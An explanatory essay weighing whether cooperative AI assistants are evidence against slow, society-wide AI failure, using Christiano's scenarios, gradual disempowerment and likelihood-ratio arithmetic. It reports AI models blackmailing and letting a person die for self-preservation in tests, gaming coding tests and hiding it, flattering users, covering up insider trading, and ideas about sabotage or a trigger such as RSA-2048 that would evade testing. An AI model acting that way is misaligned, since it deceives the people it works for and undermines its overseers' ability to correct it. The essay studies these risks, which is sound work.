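# Does helpful AI behavior in single conversations count as evidence against slow, society-wide AI failure?

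## What do slow-failure stories say, and what do they predict about ordinary conversations?

Slow failure is a kind of AI catastrophe in which people lose control or wellbeing over years, across economies and institutions, without any decisive event. In the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, one powerful system surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. Two texts are central to the slow version. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people want, described it in two parts in a short blog post, *What failure looks like* (2019). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on economics and political history.

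Both texts describe what failure would look like without predicting that it will happen. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That is a large loss, but his estimate is far from a prediction of doom.

AI assistants are mostly cooperative in conversation, and some people count that as evidence against slow failure. Whether they are right depends partly on what the slow-failure stories predict. Pleasant assistants are evidence against a story that requires surly or disobedient ones in its early years, but not against a story that requires pleasant ones.

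### Easy goals crowd out hard ones

Part I of *What failure looks like* begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone with that goal can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works, or build a model of his behavior and search for the action that gets the vote. Trial and error of this sort works for any goal with quick, easily measured results. It doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice's winning would help create the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure how well that help worked. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

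Christiano lists several pairs of goals in which the first is easy to measure and the second is hard. One pair is persuading someone and helping them figure out what is true. Another is reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime.

Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search an enormous number of strategies for the ones that improve a measurement. People try to direct that search toward goals that are hard to measure by using measurable proxies, such as profit for value to customers or a low number of complaints for good policing. The proxies work well enough for a while, but under enough optimization, good scores no longer mean that the goals are being met. The police force with the best figures is then one that hides its failures and pressures citizens not to complain.

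People notice this and fix it by improving the measure or banning the particular abuse. But the world keeps getting more complicated, until repairing the proxies is too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, guided by another easily measured target. Anyone attempting a large reform then has to work against millions of systems that are all optimizing for something simple.

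The post barely explains why people wouldn't stop before then. Clarke (2020) criticizes this gap in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* and supplies five mechanisms. Firms and governments that hold back fall behind those that don't. People who profit from the proxies lobby to keep them. Because the measured numbers are going up, people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems, and eventually the systems may resist correction. Clarke's best historical parallel is the British colonization of New Zealand. Māori chiefs needed guns to compete with one another, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, but manipulation, confiscation and fighting followed.

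One of Clarke's present-day examples is weaker. Clarke argued that American police departments keep using biased crime-prediction software because a chief who dropped it would probably see reported crime go up. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that people might on reflection prefer lower crime and lower costs even with the bias, and Clarke conceded the point. The exchange still illustrates the ambiguity Clarke had in mind.

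### Systems that seek influence

Part II is about influence-seeking systems. These are AI systems, or patterns of behavior in them, that tend to gain and keep influence whatever their designers intended. They can arise without anyone building them on purpose. Training tries out many policies (rules for what to do in each situation) and refines the ones that score well. Once the policies understand the world well enough, one that aims at influence will also score well, because developers deploy high-scoring systems and users rely on them. Developers therefore can't use the score to tell that policy from one that straightforwardly pursues the intended goal.

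Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. The worry is that influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies a little at a time, so it might settle on one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano answers that if such a system still has an imperfect idea of its goal when it becomes sophisticated, a small change toward influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a small change toward a better idea of the goal. He concludes that it is "very plausible" that influence-seeking appears by default. The argument doesn't provide a numerical estimate, and it depends on whether decent aims form early and then persist, which is a question about how training behaves in practice.

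Giving more influence to AI systems that seem nice doesn't solve the problem, because seeming nice then becomes the best way to get influence. People can build detectors for systems that only seem nice, but a detector works only while it is more capable than the systems it checks. If AI does most of the detecting, the same selection pressure applies to the detectors.

This part ends faster than Part I. Eventually people depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many automated systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a few failures, which cause others, and systems that had behaved well while it was to their advantage stop doing so. In another version there is no visible disaster, and military leaders find that an automated force does not follow their order. In both versions, the ordinary conversations take place during the build-up, which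 is the only slow stage.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano wrote both parts about a world where people fail to solve intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or operator wants, a definition from Christiano's earlier post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). The definition depends on a system's motive rather than its competence, so a system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought the person liked apples. An aligned system can also miss a bad side effect of its actions because it doesn't know enough about the world.

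Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving intent alignment would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation these depended on. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. This second reason is easier to overlook because nobody has seen a world without it.

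In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. Labor has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, who may refuse orders. Culture has a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities.

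Once AI can do the work, competition pushes employers to stop relying on people. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), illustrates this with a hammer factory whose owner likes the workers and has known their families for years. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner has to buy robots too or close. Nobody in the example is malicious, and the robots do exactly what their buyers want.

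Kulveit told CBS News that states run by AI might come to resemble oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and still is one, so institutions can survive when a state becomes less dependent on its citizens' taxes. Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else, though, and AI might change that. Kulveit and colleagues also don't think redistribution would solve the problem, because citizens living on AI wealth handed out by the state would depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

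Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the main sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in them slide toward catastrophe without real opposition, whereas people in real societies organize, fight over new technologies and sometimes turn them back. This is a real gap, though "only" is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Christiano's version also includes opposition, from badly aimed populist movements and from a few states that slow down sharply and fall behind. The remaining disagreement is about whether backlash would be stronger than competition, which a scenario can't settle.

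### Single conversations and whole societies

The stories describe large-scale harm, but most people experience AI through individual interactions. Interaction-level evidence is what someone observes in a single conversation or task, such as whether the AI did what the user wanted. An aggregate effect is a change in a whole population, market or institution, and it need not equal the sum of the effects on individual users. In the hammer factory, each instruction to a robot is an interaction, and each goes well. The town's lost wages are an aggregate effect and would not appear in any transcript of those instructions.

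In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model the aggregate loss of human influence mathematically. Their model looks at decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. Human influence shrinks when people drop out of those coalitions, when AI systems join them, or when AI systems shape which options reach the people who still decide. At the end point, one minimal coalition decides everything, though along the way "no single change appears catastrophic". In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense while millions of them leave no human really deciding anything. The model shows that such erosion could be defined and tracked, but not that it is under way. Nor would a low level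 of human influence at one moment prove the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanence also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

Distortions in single conversations could contribute to society-wide failure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the term situational disempowerment for one person's loss of accurate beliefs, authentic value judgments or actions that fit their values in a given situation. The paper argues that before people compete with autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who work alongside AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, small distortions in conversations become distortions in work that matters to the economy and culture. This is a conjecture, and it requires the distortions to be common and similar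 enough that they don't cancel out.

### What to expect in the early years

Part I predicts mostly helpful conversations, because approval is easy to measure and developers can train for it. Early on, people mostly approve of what benefits them, so much of the help is real. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while and expects patches to fix early problems. Some signs of the failure should still appear in conversations, because an assistant that makes a user feel less uncertain earns a good rating whether or not the user has learned anything. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says flattering and deceiving people is a really simple way for a system to earn reward it doesn't deserve. We should therefore expect high user satisfaction, along with some flattery and false reassurance, the crude forms of which should become rarer as developers catch them.

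Part II also predicts helpful conversations, because influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful. At the start, such systems sell good services, give sensible-looking advice, try to make people happy, and look as innocuous as they can. A system that misbehaved early would gain nothing, because people or other AI systems would correct it. Christiano says in the talk that "while takeover is impossible, all models behave well". But he thinks it very likely that some AI systems will do something crazy on a small scale, and expects that if the danger is real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of it in advance. He doesn't know whether training against the failures people catch would teach a system to behave well or only to avoid misbehavior that people would catch. If developers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve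 as a warning.

Gradual disempowerment predicts helpful conversations more strongly than either of Christiano's parts, because it can't start without them. Firms and governments hand work to AI when AI does the work well. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours describes early adopters whose success pushes their competitors to adopt AI too, with signs of drift appearing only later. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so wages could also look reassuring for some time. Assistants that stayed unreliable would count against this thesis, since nobody would need to replace people with them. Boudreaux says that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he never thought he'd manage. He also now writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything,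 because he worries that he'll accept whatever it gives him.

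## Why do some people take helpful AI as evidence against catastrophe?

All of the slow-failure stories lead us to expect mostly helpful assistants in the early years. Many older warnings about AI gave a different impression. They described machines that followed instructions with disastrous literalness, or that came out of training with strange aims of their own. People who find today's cooperative AI reassuring are mostly answering those older warnings. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

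1. Theories of AI catastrophe rest on claims about what training does to an AI system. One such claim is that it is extremely hard to get a system to do what people mean.
2. These claims cover the systems people train today, so if they were true, some of the predicted trouble should already be visible.
3. Every day, millions of people use AI, often in situations that never came up in its training, and it nearly always cooperates.
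4. On a rival view, AI systems mostly turn out the way their training pushes them. People who held this view expected cooperation.
5. The evidence therefore favors the rival view, and people should think catastrophe less likely than they did before.

The argument is hard to reject outright because it concludes only that catastrophe is less likely. If GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, had been impossible to steer, pessimists would have counted that as evidence for their view, so they have to count its helpfulness as at least some evidence against it. People disagree about how much it counts, which depends on whether the theories of catastrophe gave reason to expect trouble by now.

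### Did pessimists expect GPT-4 to be difficult?

Matthew Barnett, who worries less about an AI takeover than most people in these debates, agrees that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group of the well-known pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, never expected a powerful AI to be too stupid to understand human values. But he remembers its researchers treating it as hard to build something that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. Anyone can now get a decent approximation of this by asking GPT-4 in plain English. Barnett's essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

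The usual reply is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to know them. Barnett answers that language models know what people want and also do it. He doesn't think the problem is solved, and he accepts that what works on GPT-4 may fail on an AI far more capable than any person. He still wants the people who were worried to become noticeably less worried.

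The same disagreement came up in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a thread on the forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. One commenter recalled an old kind of example, in which an AI told to get someone's mother out of a burning building blows her out of the window. The commenter wrote that failures like that no longer seem a major worry.

A sharper critic in the thread argued that theories of catastrophe do make predictions about present systems, and that several of those predictions were wrong. If human goals are complex and fragile, it should have been very hard to get GPT-4 to help people with ordinary tasks. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles in English, such as "be nice", and the model judges possible training examples against them. If it is confusing for an AI to reason about itself, this method should have gone badly, but it worked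 well.

Most of these are predictions the critic derived from other people's theories after the results were known, which is easier than finding a forecast that someone made beforehand. The critic did report one real disagreement that came before the result, about whether researchers could change a model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. The critic correctly expected this to work, and the other person did not.

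A defender of the standard view replied that AI should "look pretty great until it explodes", and compared the demand for early predictions to asking for predictions about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed. The defender's point was that both theories fit a helpful GPT-4 equally well, so its helpfulness doesn't favor either one. The defender offered to count it as real evidence if everyone was still alive in 20 or 30 years. The critic thought this was far too generous to the pessimists, because a theory compatible with almost anything before the disaster should become less credible relative to one that correctly predicts what happens.

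Another participant said that things had gone "basically exactly" as expected, and that they would have predicted GPT-4's behavior correctly if someone had told them in 2019 how OpenAI would train it. They expected training on human ratings to break down later, in systems that understand their own situation well and can pursue goals independently. Even then, they didn't expect a chatbot that carries out requests too literally, because a capable system would have no reason to fail so stupidly.

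Memories of what people believed in 2019 are poor evidence, but some written record exists, and it supports both sides a little. It includes Soares's sentence and an older comment, quoted in the thread, which warned that methods that stop household robots from breaking vases might fail badly on very intelligent systems. People who thought that specifying human values was a large part of the difficulty should have become more optimistic after GPT-4, but those who had always expected the difficulty to come later had less reason to.

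### Good behavior before a turn

The pessimists' best written evidence is a scenario in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines decades in which AI drives trains, cars and military vehicles and occasionally makes fatal mistakes. Accidents fall with each improvement, and people sensibly conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter. The group takes this as a reason to go ahead. Once the system is strong enough, it turns on them, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

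Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now directs the AI Futures Project, cited this passage to argue against Barnett. *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, a page of Barnett's forum discussions, includes much of their exchange. Barnett answered that Bostrom's story supports the pessimists only if current models are pretending to be benevolent as part of a long-term plan, and he saw no sign of that. He said the models can explain what an off switch is and what would happen if someone used it, but this knowledge hasn't by default given them a drive to keep themselves running.

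Kokotajlo pointed out that Bostrom had also allowed that an AI might sincerely try to help until it became intelligent enough to realize something that changed its plans. There would then be no pretense to detect beforehand, so Barnett's question doesn't refute this version. But if the AI is sincere at first, sincere help today can't be evidence of a coming turn, and the case for expecting one has to rest entirely on theory.

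Kokotajlo and Barnett partly agreed. Kokotajlo conceded that Bostrom seems to have expected understanding and agency (the ability to pursue goals independently) to grow together, so it was a pleasant surprise that models understood a lot before they could do much on their own. He had grown more optimistic over about five years, though less than half of that change was due to language models. Still, he wrote, "our core problems remain". He expected AI systems to start seriously resisting correction only once they were good at pursuing ambitious goals over long periods. When Barnett asked how sudden that would be, Kokotajlo had no ready answer, but he agreed that a long period of half-capable agents would raise the question of what people should expect to see during it.

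Vladimir Nesov, another participant, went further and concluded that the behavior of present systems isn't evidence either way. He argued that the reasons for an AI to scheme exist whether or not any current AI can act on them, and that those same reasons make compliance the better choice for a weak AI.

Optimists can reasonably reply that many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that a model too weak to take over should also be too weak to keep every trace of such a plan out of what it writes. As of late 2025, they could point out that nobody had found a model whose reasoning was working toward world takeover. But some kinds of sabotage don't need much reasoning. A model could spoil an experiment by reversing a sign in the code, without revealing the sabotage in its written reasoning.

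### Are today's systems the right ones to study?

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis rejects the whole argument. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Ruthenis starts from people because they are the only known example of what the warnings describe. People can model the world, plot in secret and steer events toward what they want, and some are much better at this than others. They also fight bitterly over small differences in values. Ruthenis argues that an AI with those abilities and more would be dangerous for the same reasons.

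Ruthenis thought that language models weren't AGI. On this view, evidence that they don't plot is further evidence that they aren't AGI, and it reveals little about how an AGI would behave. Similarly, studying gorilla brains won't help anyone win an argument with a human about moral philosophy, although both animals are clever. Ruthenis thought developers could make language models a thousand times larger without any risk that one would decide to kill everyone.

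Ruthenis believed that the same limits that made language models safe also kept them from making great scientific discoveries, so any research that made them capable of such discoveries would also make them unsafe. Ruthenis worried that an optimist would correctly conclude that current AI is safe, and still believe it after making a small design change that made it false.

The claim about discoveries has turned out to be wrong, since AI systems built on language models have now made major discoveries in mathematics. This damages the rest of the argument whether or not great ability and danger arrive together. If they do, today's systems are already among those worth studying, and their behavior is relevant data. If they don't, Ruthenis was wrong to treat the two limits as one.

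A commenter had already called "nearly no data" an overstatement, because researchers can learn a lot from careful experiments on current AI, such as deliberately building models with a particular flaw. The commenter did accept the narrower claim that the absence of catastrophic behavior in ordinary chatbots is little evidence about much more powerful systems. Ruthenis admitted that a taste for provocative titles might have played a part, but mostly stood by the post. The narrower claim is the one that matters here, because most people's reassurance comes from ordinary chatbots.

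### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the optimistic argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu all work at the AI company Mechanize, and they acknowledge that their critics say their work will destroy the world. The paper replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI goals very unlike human ones, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but left them wanting other things, such as ice cream.

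Barnett and colleagues object that this theory is about the results of existing training methods, so it should be testable on existing models. Millions of people talk to AI every day and often give it new tools, yet they "rarely, if ever" catch it plotting to kill everyone. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't be tested until it is too late to matter. They add that pessimists didn't foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

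Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train a model repeatedly until it says friendly things, so its friendly words reveal little about what is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could raise the same doubt about any person. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, and we assume generosity unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

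The comparison leaves out how the coworker got the job. If a company had tried out thousands of people and kept only those who brought cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of good character, though still no reason to suspect harm. We also trust coworkers partly because we know a lot about people in general, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

A more practical objection, from a commenter who signs as S.K., is that no known AI model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model would gain nothing by destroying humanity. We should therefore expect models not to plot this, whatever their goals are. The objection is fair for world-ending plots, but it doesn't explain why models would also avoid smaller betrayals that they could carry out and profit from, which are a better test of their goals.

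### How cooperative are current models?

Yudkowsky and Soares list some smaller betrayals in an online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in tests. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several companies' models let a person die to preserve themselves. This qualifies what Barnett had said about off switches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

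Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is rare, and that it is recognizably human, so it supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. S.K. replies that nobody had to trick Grok. An employee had apparently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and that was enough to produce the behavior. Whether the drives are human or alien matters little for slow failure, because flattery can distort people's beliefs in either case.

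Cheating on coding tasks is also more common than extreme antisemitism. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, Anthropic reports giving the model coding tasks that had no honest solution. Although the model was instructed by the prompt not to write code that merely passed the tests, and to speak up if a task was infeasible, it cheated in 35% of cases.

Everyday use produces failures that are harder to classify. In late 2025 one user asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF and got invented ones. When the user insisted on real quotations, it invented more. The user thought the model had optimized its answer to look good and had hidden that it couldn't read the file. Others saw an ordinary error, since a made-up quotation will resemble what the user asked for. When another person tried the same file, a free version of ChatGPT immediately said it couldn't read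 the file, while a paid version found a real quotation elsewhere on the web without mentioning the problem.

The disagreement about motive is hard to settle, but either way, a user who doesn't check the quotations will count the conversation as a success. So some of the evidence for cooperation comes from answers that only looked cooperative. Nobody can tell how much from users' impressions alone, though most people who ask for help with a recipe or an email do get it.

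The record looks worse when AI carries out tasks instead of answering questions. One daily user complained that models disable code tests and then pretend to have solved the problem. In an experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, a ChatGPT-powered trading agent under pressure to perform received a tip about an unannounced merger, bought shares on it and covered this up. An optimist replied that the agent had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted the trade, and that instructions strongly discouraging such behavior almost eliminated it. But clear instructions didn't stop Claude Opus 4.5 from cheating.

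Given these cases, the claim that AI nearly always cooperates applies only to conversation, where people have the most experience with it. The cases also fit Kokotajlo's expectation that trouble would come with agency, though they don't reveal a plan to overthrow anyone and are much milder than the severe resistance to correction he had in mind.

### What carries over to slow failure

Barnett and colleagues argue against the claim that AI will have alien motives and kill everyone. Slow failure depends only partly on that claim. Their argument is strongest against Christiano's influence-seeking systems, because those systems also have motives that nobody intended. If training reliably gives models decent aims early on, and those aims last, such systems become less likely. Friendly conversations are weak evidence of lasting decent aims, since Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to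 be friendly at first too.

The absence of murderous plots is almost no evidence against the scenario in which easily measured goals crowd out better ones, because that scenario doesn't require any system to have sinister goals. Barnett and colleagues even give the scenario some support. They write that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in current AI, such as flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). We would expect to see both in single conversations if developers were training AI on proxies for real benefit.

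Barnett also concedes in his forum comments that companies probably won't align AI with the good of humanity as a whole, because customers won't pay for it. Someone who signs up for ChatGPT wants help with their own work, not a system that does whatever is best for everyone. He doesn't find this very pessimistic, since businesses already work for their shareholders and the world gets by. But it means that the cooperation people observe is with customers. A landlord's assistant and a tenant's assistant can both be helpful whether rents rise or fall.

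Barnett's argument against takeover has a similar gap. He reasons that an AI might not attempt a violent takeover even if it would be easy, because compromise with people could bring it almost as much with fewer losses. Kokotajlo replied that people should also worry about lawful, peaceful takeovers. In one of his deliberately extreme examples, AI systems persuade politicians to legalize the heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which then boil the oceans. In another, an AI-made ideology leads people to willingly give up their food to feed a growing robot economy. Milder versions of these scenarios resemble slow failure, and the drawbacks of violence wouldn't prevent them.

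Someone can be optimistic about alignment and still worry about gradual disempowerment, because the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues begins with AI that does what its owners ask. At least one researcher who argued in 2025 that intent alignment was basically happening by default still listed gradual disempowerment among the problems to work on next. The argument for optimism was that models learn what is good from the text they train on, that further training easily strengthens this, and that each generation can help supervise the next. The concern was that although markets had served people remarkably well so far, economic incentives might not continue to do so.

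The charge of unfalsifiability is harder to answer for slow failure. If the hypothesis fits both helpful and unhelpful assistants, helpful ones are little evidence for it. Christiano described an early period of useful, agreeable AI in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so he wasn't explaining away a failed prediction. But optimists expected useful AI too. To be taken seriously, the slow-failure hypothesis has to predict something that optimists don't expect and that we could observe before the damage is irreversible. Conversations are a poor place to look for this, but wages, elections and courts may be better.

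Barnett and colleagues also argue that people make technologies safe by releasing them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. This is how language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect AI to go through a long middle period when it can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. On the face of it, this argument is even stronger against slow failure than against sudden takeover, because people would have years to make repairs.

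The repairs to language models worked under favorable conditions, though. Users could see a bad answer, they knew which product had produced it, and the company lost customers if it didn't respond. If each employer in a town makes a sensible decision to automate, residents have nobody to report the combined effects to. The Microsoft example also offers limited reassurance, because Microsoft is one company in an economy that still runs on human workers and customers. Slow failure would involve many organizations that are just as hard to switch off and need people much less.

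## How far should a helpful conversation change our minds?

Most people in these debates agree that helpful AI is at least slight evidence against catastrophe, but they rarely say how strong that evidence is. For slow failure, we can roughly estimate its strength. The estimate depends on guesses, but by doing the arithmetic we can see which of them affect the result.

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another. It says how far the observation should move belief. The rule is simplest when we write beliefs as odds:

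new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives slow failure a 20% chance, and thinks helpful assistants are 95% likely at this stage if slow failure is on its way and 97% likely if it isn't. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.97, or about 0.98. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio shows that, after seeing helpful assistants, this person should lower their estimate from 20% to about 19.7%.

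Helpful conversations would be much stronger evidence against a rival account, in which AI becomes difficult to work with early on. If helpful assistants were only 50% likely by now under that account, seeing them would lower a 20% belief in it to about 11%. Barnett, in effect, accuses the pessimists of having given this kind of account before GPT-4.

An optimist could object that 95% is too high. At 80%, belief in slow failure would fall to 17%, which is still a modest change. To justify a larger change, the optimist would have to show that the slow-failure stories gave us good reason to expect unhelpful assistants by now. That is hard to show for Christiano's version, which described useful and agreeable AI in advance.

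Seeing unhelpful assistants would have changed our belief in slow failure much more. In the first example, unhelpful assistants are 5% likely under slow failure and 3% likely otherwise, so seeing them would have raised the probability of slow failure from 20% to 29%. Seeing helpful assistants lowers it only slightly because we already expected them to be helpful.

### Why a million conversations aren't a million tests

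People have had an enormous number of good conversations with AI, and applying the likelihood ratio again for each one would make us far too confident that slow failure won't happen. It would cut belief in slow failure from 20% to about 3% after 100 conversations, and to less than one in a billion after 1,000. Good conversations about everyday tasks, such as recipes and spreadsheets, can't justify that much confidence about the future of the world's institutions.

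The mistake is to treat the conversations as independent tests. We can multiply the ratios only if, assuming a hypothesis is true, knowing how one conversation went doesn't help us predict the next. But most conversations with AI involve the same few models, which a handful of companies trained in similar ways. They also take place at the same stage of deployment, when people still hold most jobs and can still correct much of what goes wrong. If one conversation goes well, the next probably will too, whatever happens to society in the long run.

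A second made-up example shows how soon further good conversations stop changing our belief. Suppose the chance of a good conversation depends only on whether developers have made the current generation of assistants cooperative. The chance that they have is 95% if slow failure is coming and 97% otherwise. Cooperative assistants give a good conversation 99% of the time and uncooperative ones 60% of the time. One good conversation then lowers a 20% belief in slow failure to 19.9%, and ten in a row lower it to 19.7%. Another million would leave it at 19.7%, because after ten we can already be almost certain that the assistants are cooperative.

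A million conversations can help us estimate precisely how often current assistants invent a quotation or flatter a user, but most of the uncertainty about slow failure isn't about how today's assistants behave. Similarly, we could learn a lot about yesterday's weather by asking 100 neighbors whether it rained, but hardly anything about whether the climate is getting drier.

New generations of models provide some new evidence, since each could have turned out badly. But even if we treated a dozen generations as fully independent tests, with the same ratio each time, belief would fall only from 20% to about 16%. They aren't fully independent, because the same companies build on earlier methods and don't release models that users can't stand.

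More varied evidence would help more than a larger amount of the same kind. If an AI behaved well while running part of a business for a year, with nobody checking most of its decisions, that would be partly independent evidence, because a chatbot hasn't been in that situation. It would still concern only one system and the business that used it.

### Each part of the slow-failure story needs its own ratio

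The hypothesis of slow failure combines different claims about AI, although we have treated it as a single claim in the examples so far. The same conversation can affect our confidence in each claim differently.

Proxy failure, in which easily measured goals crowd out better ones, should come with good ratings early on. Clarke's example is CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that it was really down about 40%. Much of the improvement was real, but the measurement made it look about twice as large. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough, but they fit the pattern Christiano described.

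User satisfaction could mislead us in the same way. An assistant is about equally likely to get a high rating whether or not proxy failure is under way, so a high rating should hardly change our minds. A conversation would be more informative if we could check whether it benefited the user without asking them. The case for proxy failure rests on the assumption that AI will stay much better at goals that are easy to measure than at goals that are hard to measure. That assumption would look weaker if assistants turned out to be as good at helping Bob work out how to vote as they are at persuading him. Bob's thanks can't establish this, because he might also thank an assistant that had merely persuaded him.

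Disempowerment by aligned systems can't begin until AI is useful, so helpfulness is almost no evidence about this thesis and may slightly support it. If helpful assistants were 99% likely under the thesis and 97% likely otherwise, seeing them would raise a 20% belief in it to 20.3%. That increase is too small to matter, but it is still an increase, whereas people tend to find helpful AI reassuring. How much of a person's job AI can do should affect this belief more. A single conversation can provide a glimpse of that, but a friendly tone isn't further evidence of it.

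Evidence about single systems could matter most for the influence-seeking part of the story, because that part makes a claim about what motivates them. How much this evidence should change our minds depends on whether the test could distinguish a cooperative system from one that only appears cooperative. An ordinary request, such as one for a cover letter, can't do this well, because both kinds of system would probably do a good job.

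A better test would give the system something to gain from misbehaving and good reason to think nobody would notice. If influence-seeking systems passed such a test only half the time, and other systems passed 97% of the time, a pass would be as strong evidence against influence-seeking as helpfulness was against the rival story. It would lower the probability that a system seeks influence from 20% to about 11%.

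We don't know how often an influence-seeking system would pass, though. A capable one might recognize the test, or it might wait for a signal that testers can't fake. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published number whose two very large prime factors nobody knew when he suggested it. A system could behave well until it came across the factors, and testers couldn't show it the factors without knowing them. This doesn't mean that any existing system works that way, but it makes a pass weaker evidence against influence-seeking in more capable systems, unless researchers can also examine how a system decides what to do.

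### Does permanent failure require systems that seek power?

The best argument for giving more weight to friendly AI is that the account of proxy failure doesn't explain why people would keep pursuing bad targets. People choose bad targets all the time, but they often notice the damage and choose better ones. Proxy failure can be a lasting catastrophe only if something stops them from making that correction. If only power-seeking AI could stop them, evidence about the motives of single systems would bear on proxy failure too.

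Clarke doesn't make this argument. Four of Clarke's five mechanisms could operate without AI systems that resist correction. Rohin Shah commented that he expected the problem to become permanent mainly because of dependence on AI and opposition from AI. He considered the other mechanisms less important but still relevant, so his view doesn't make opposition essential.

A commenter in a later forum discussion made the stronger claim that none of Clarke's mechanisms would be enough without power-seeking. Competition and honest disagreement make bad targets hard to fix, but the commenter saw no reason why they would make this much harder in several hundred years than they do now. The commenter also argued that if companies capture their regulators, the problem is the companies' bad values, which better-aligned AI wouldn't solve, and that a society that can't do without AI isn't necessarily stuck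 with bad AI. For example, YouTube's recommendation system first maximized clicks, but the company later changed it to learn from what people said they wanted. Another participant agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. Without it, AI's failure to help with something like improving government would be a missed opportunity rather than, in itself, a threat to humanity's future.

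Suppose that scenarios with influence-seeking systems account for only a quarter of someone's 20% belief in slow failure. In the other scenarios, systems pass the better test for influence-seeking 97% of the time, the same rate as when no failure is coming. A pass then lowers the total from 20% to about 18%. But if every slow failure requires influence-seeking systems, the same pass lowers it to about 11%. The disagreement about permanence therefore makes a bigger difference than most disagreements about how nice current models are.

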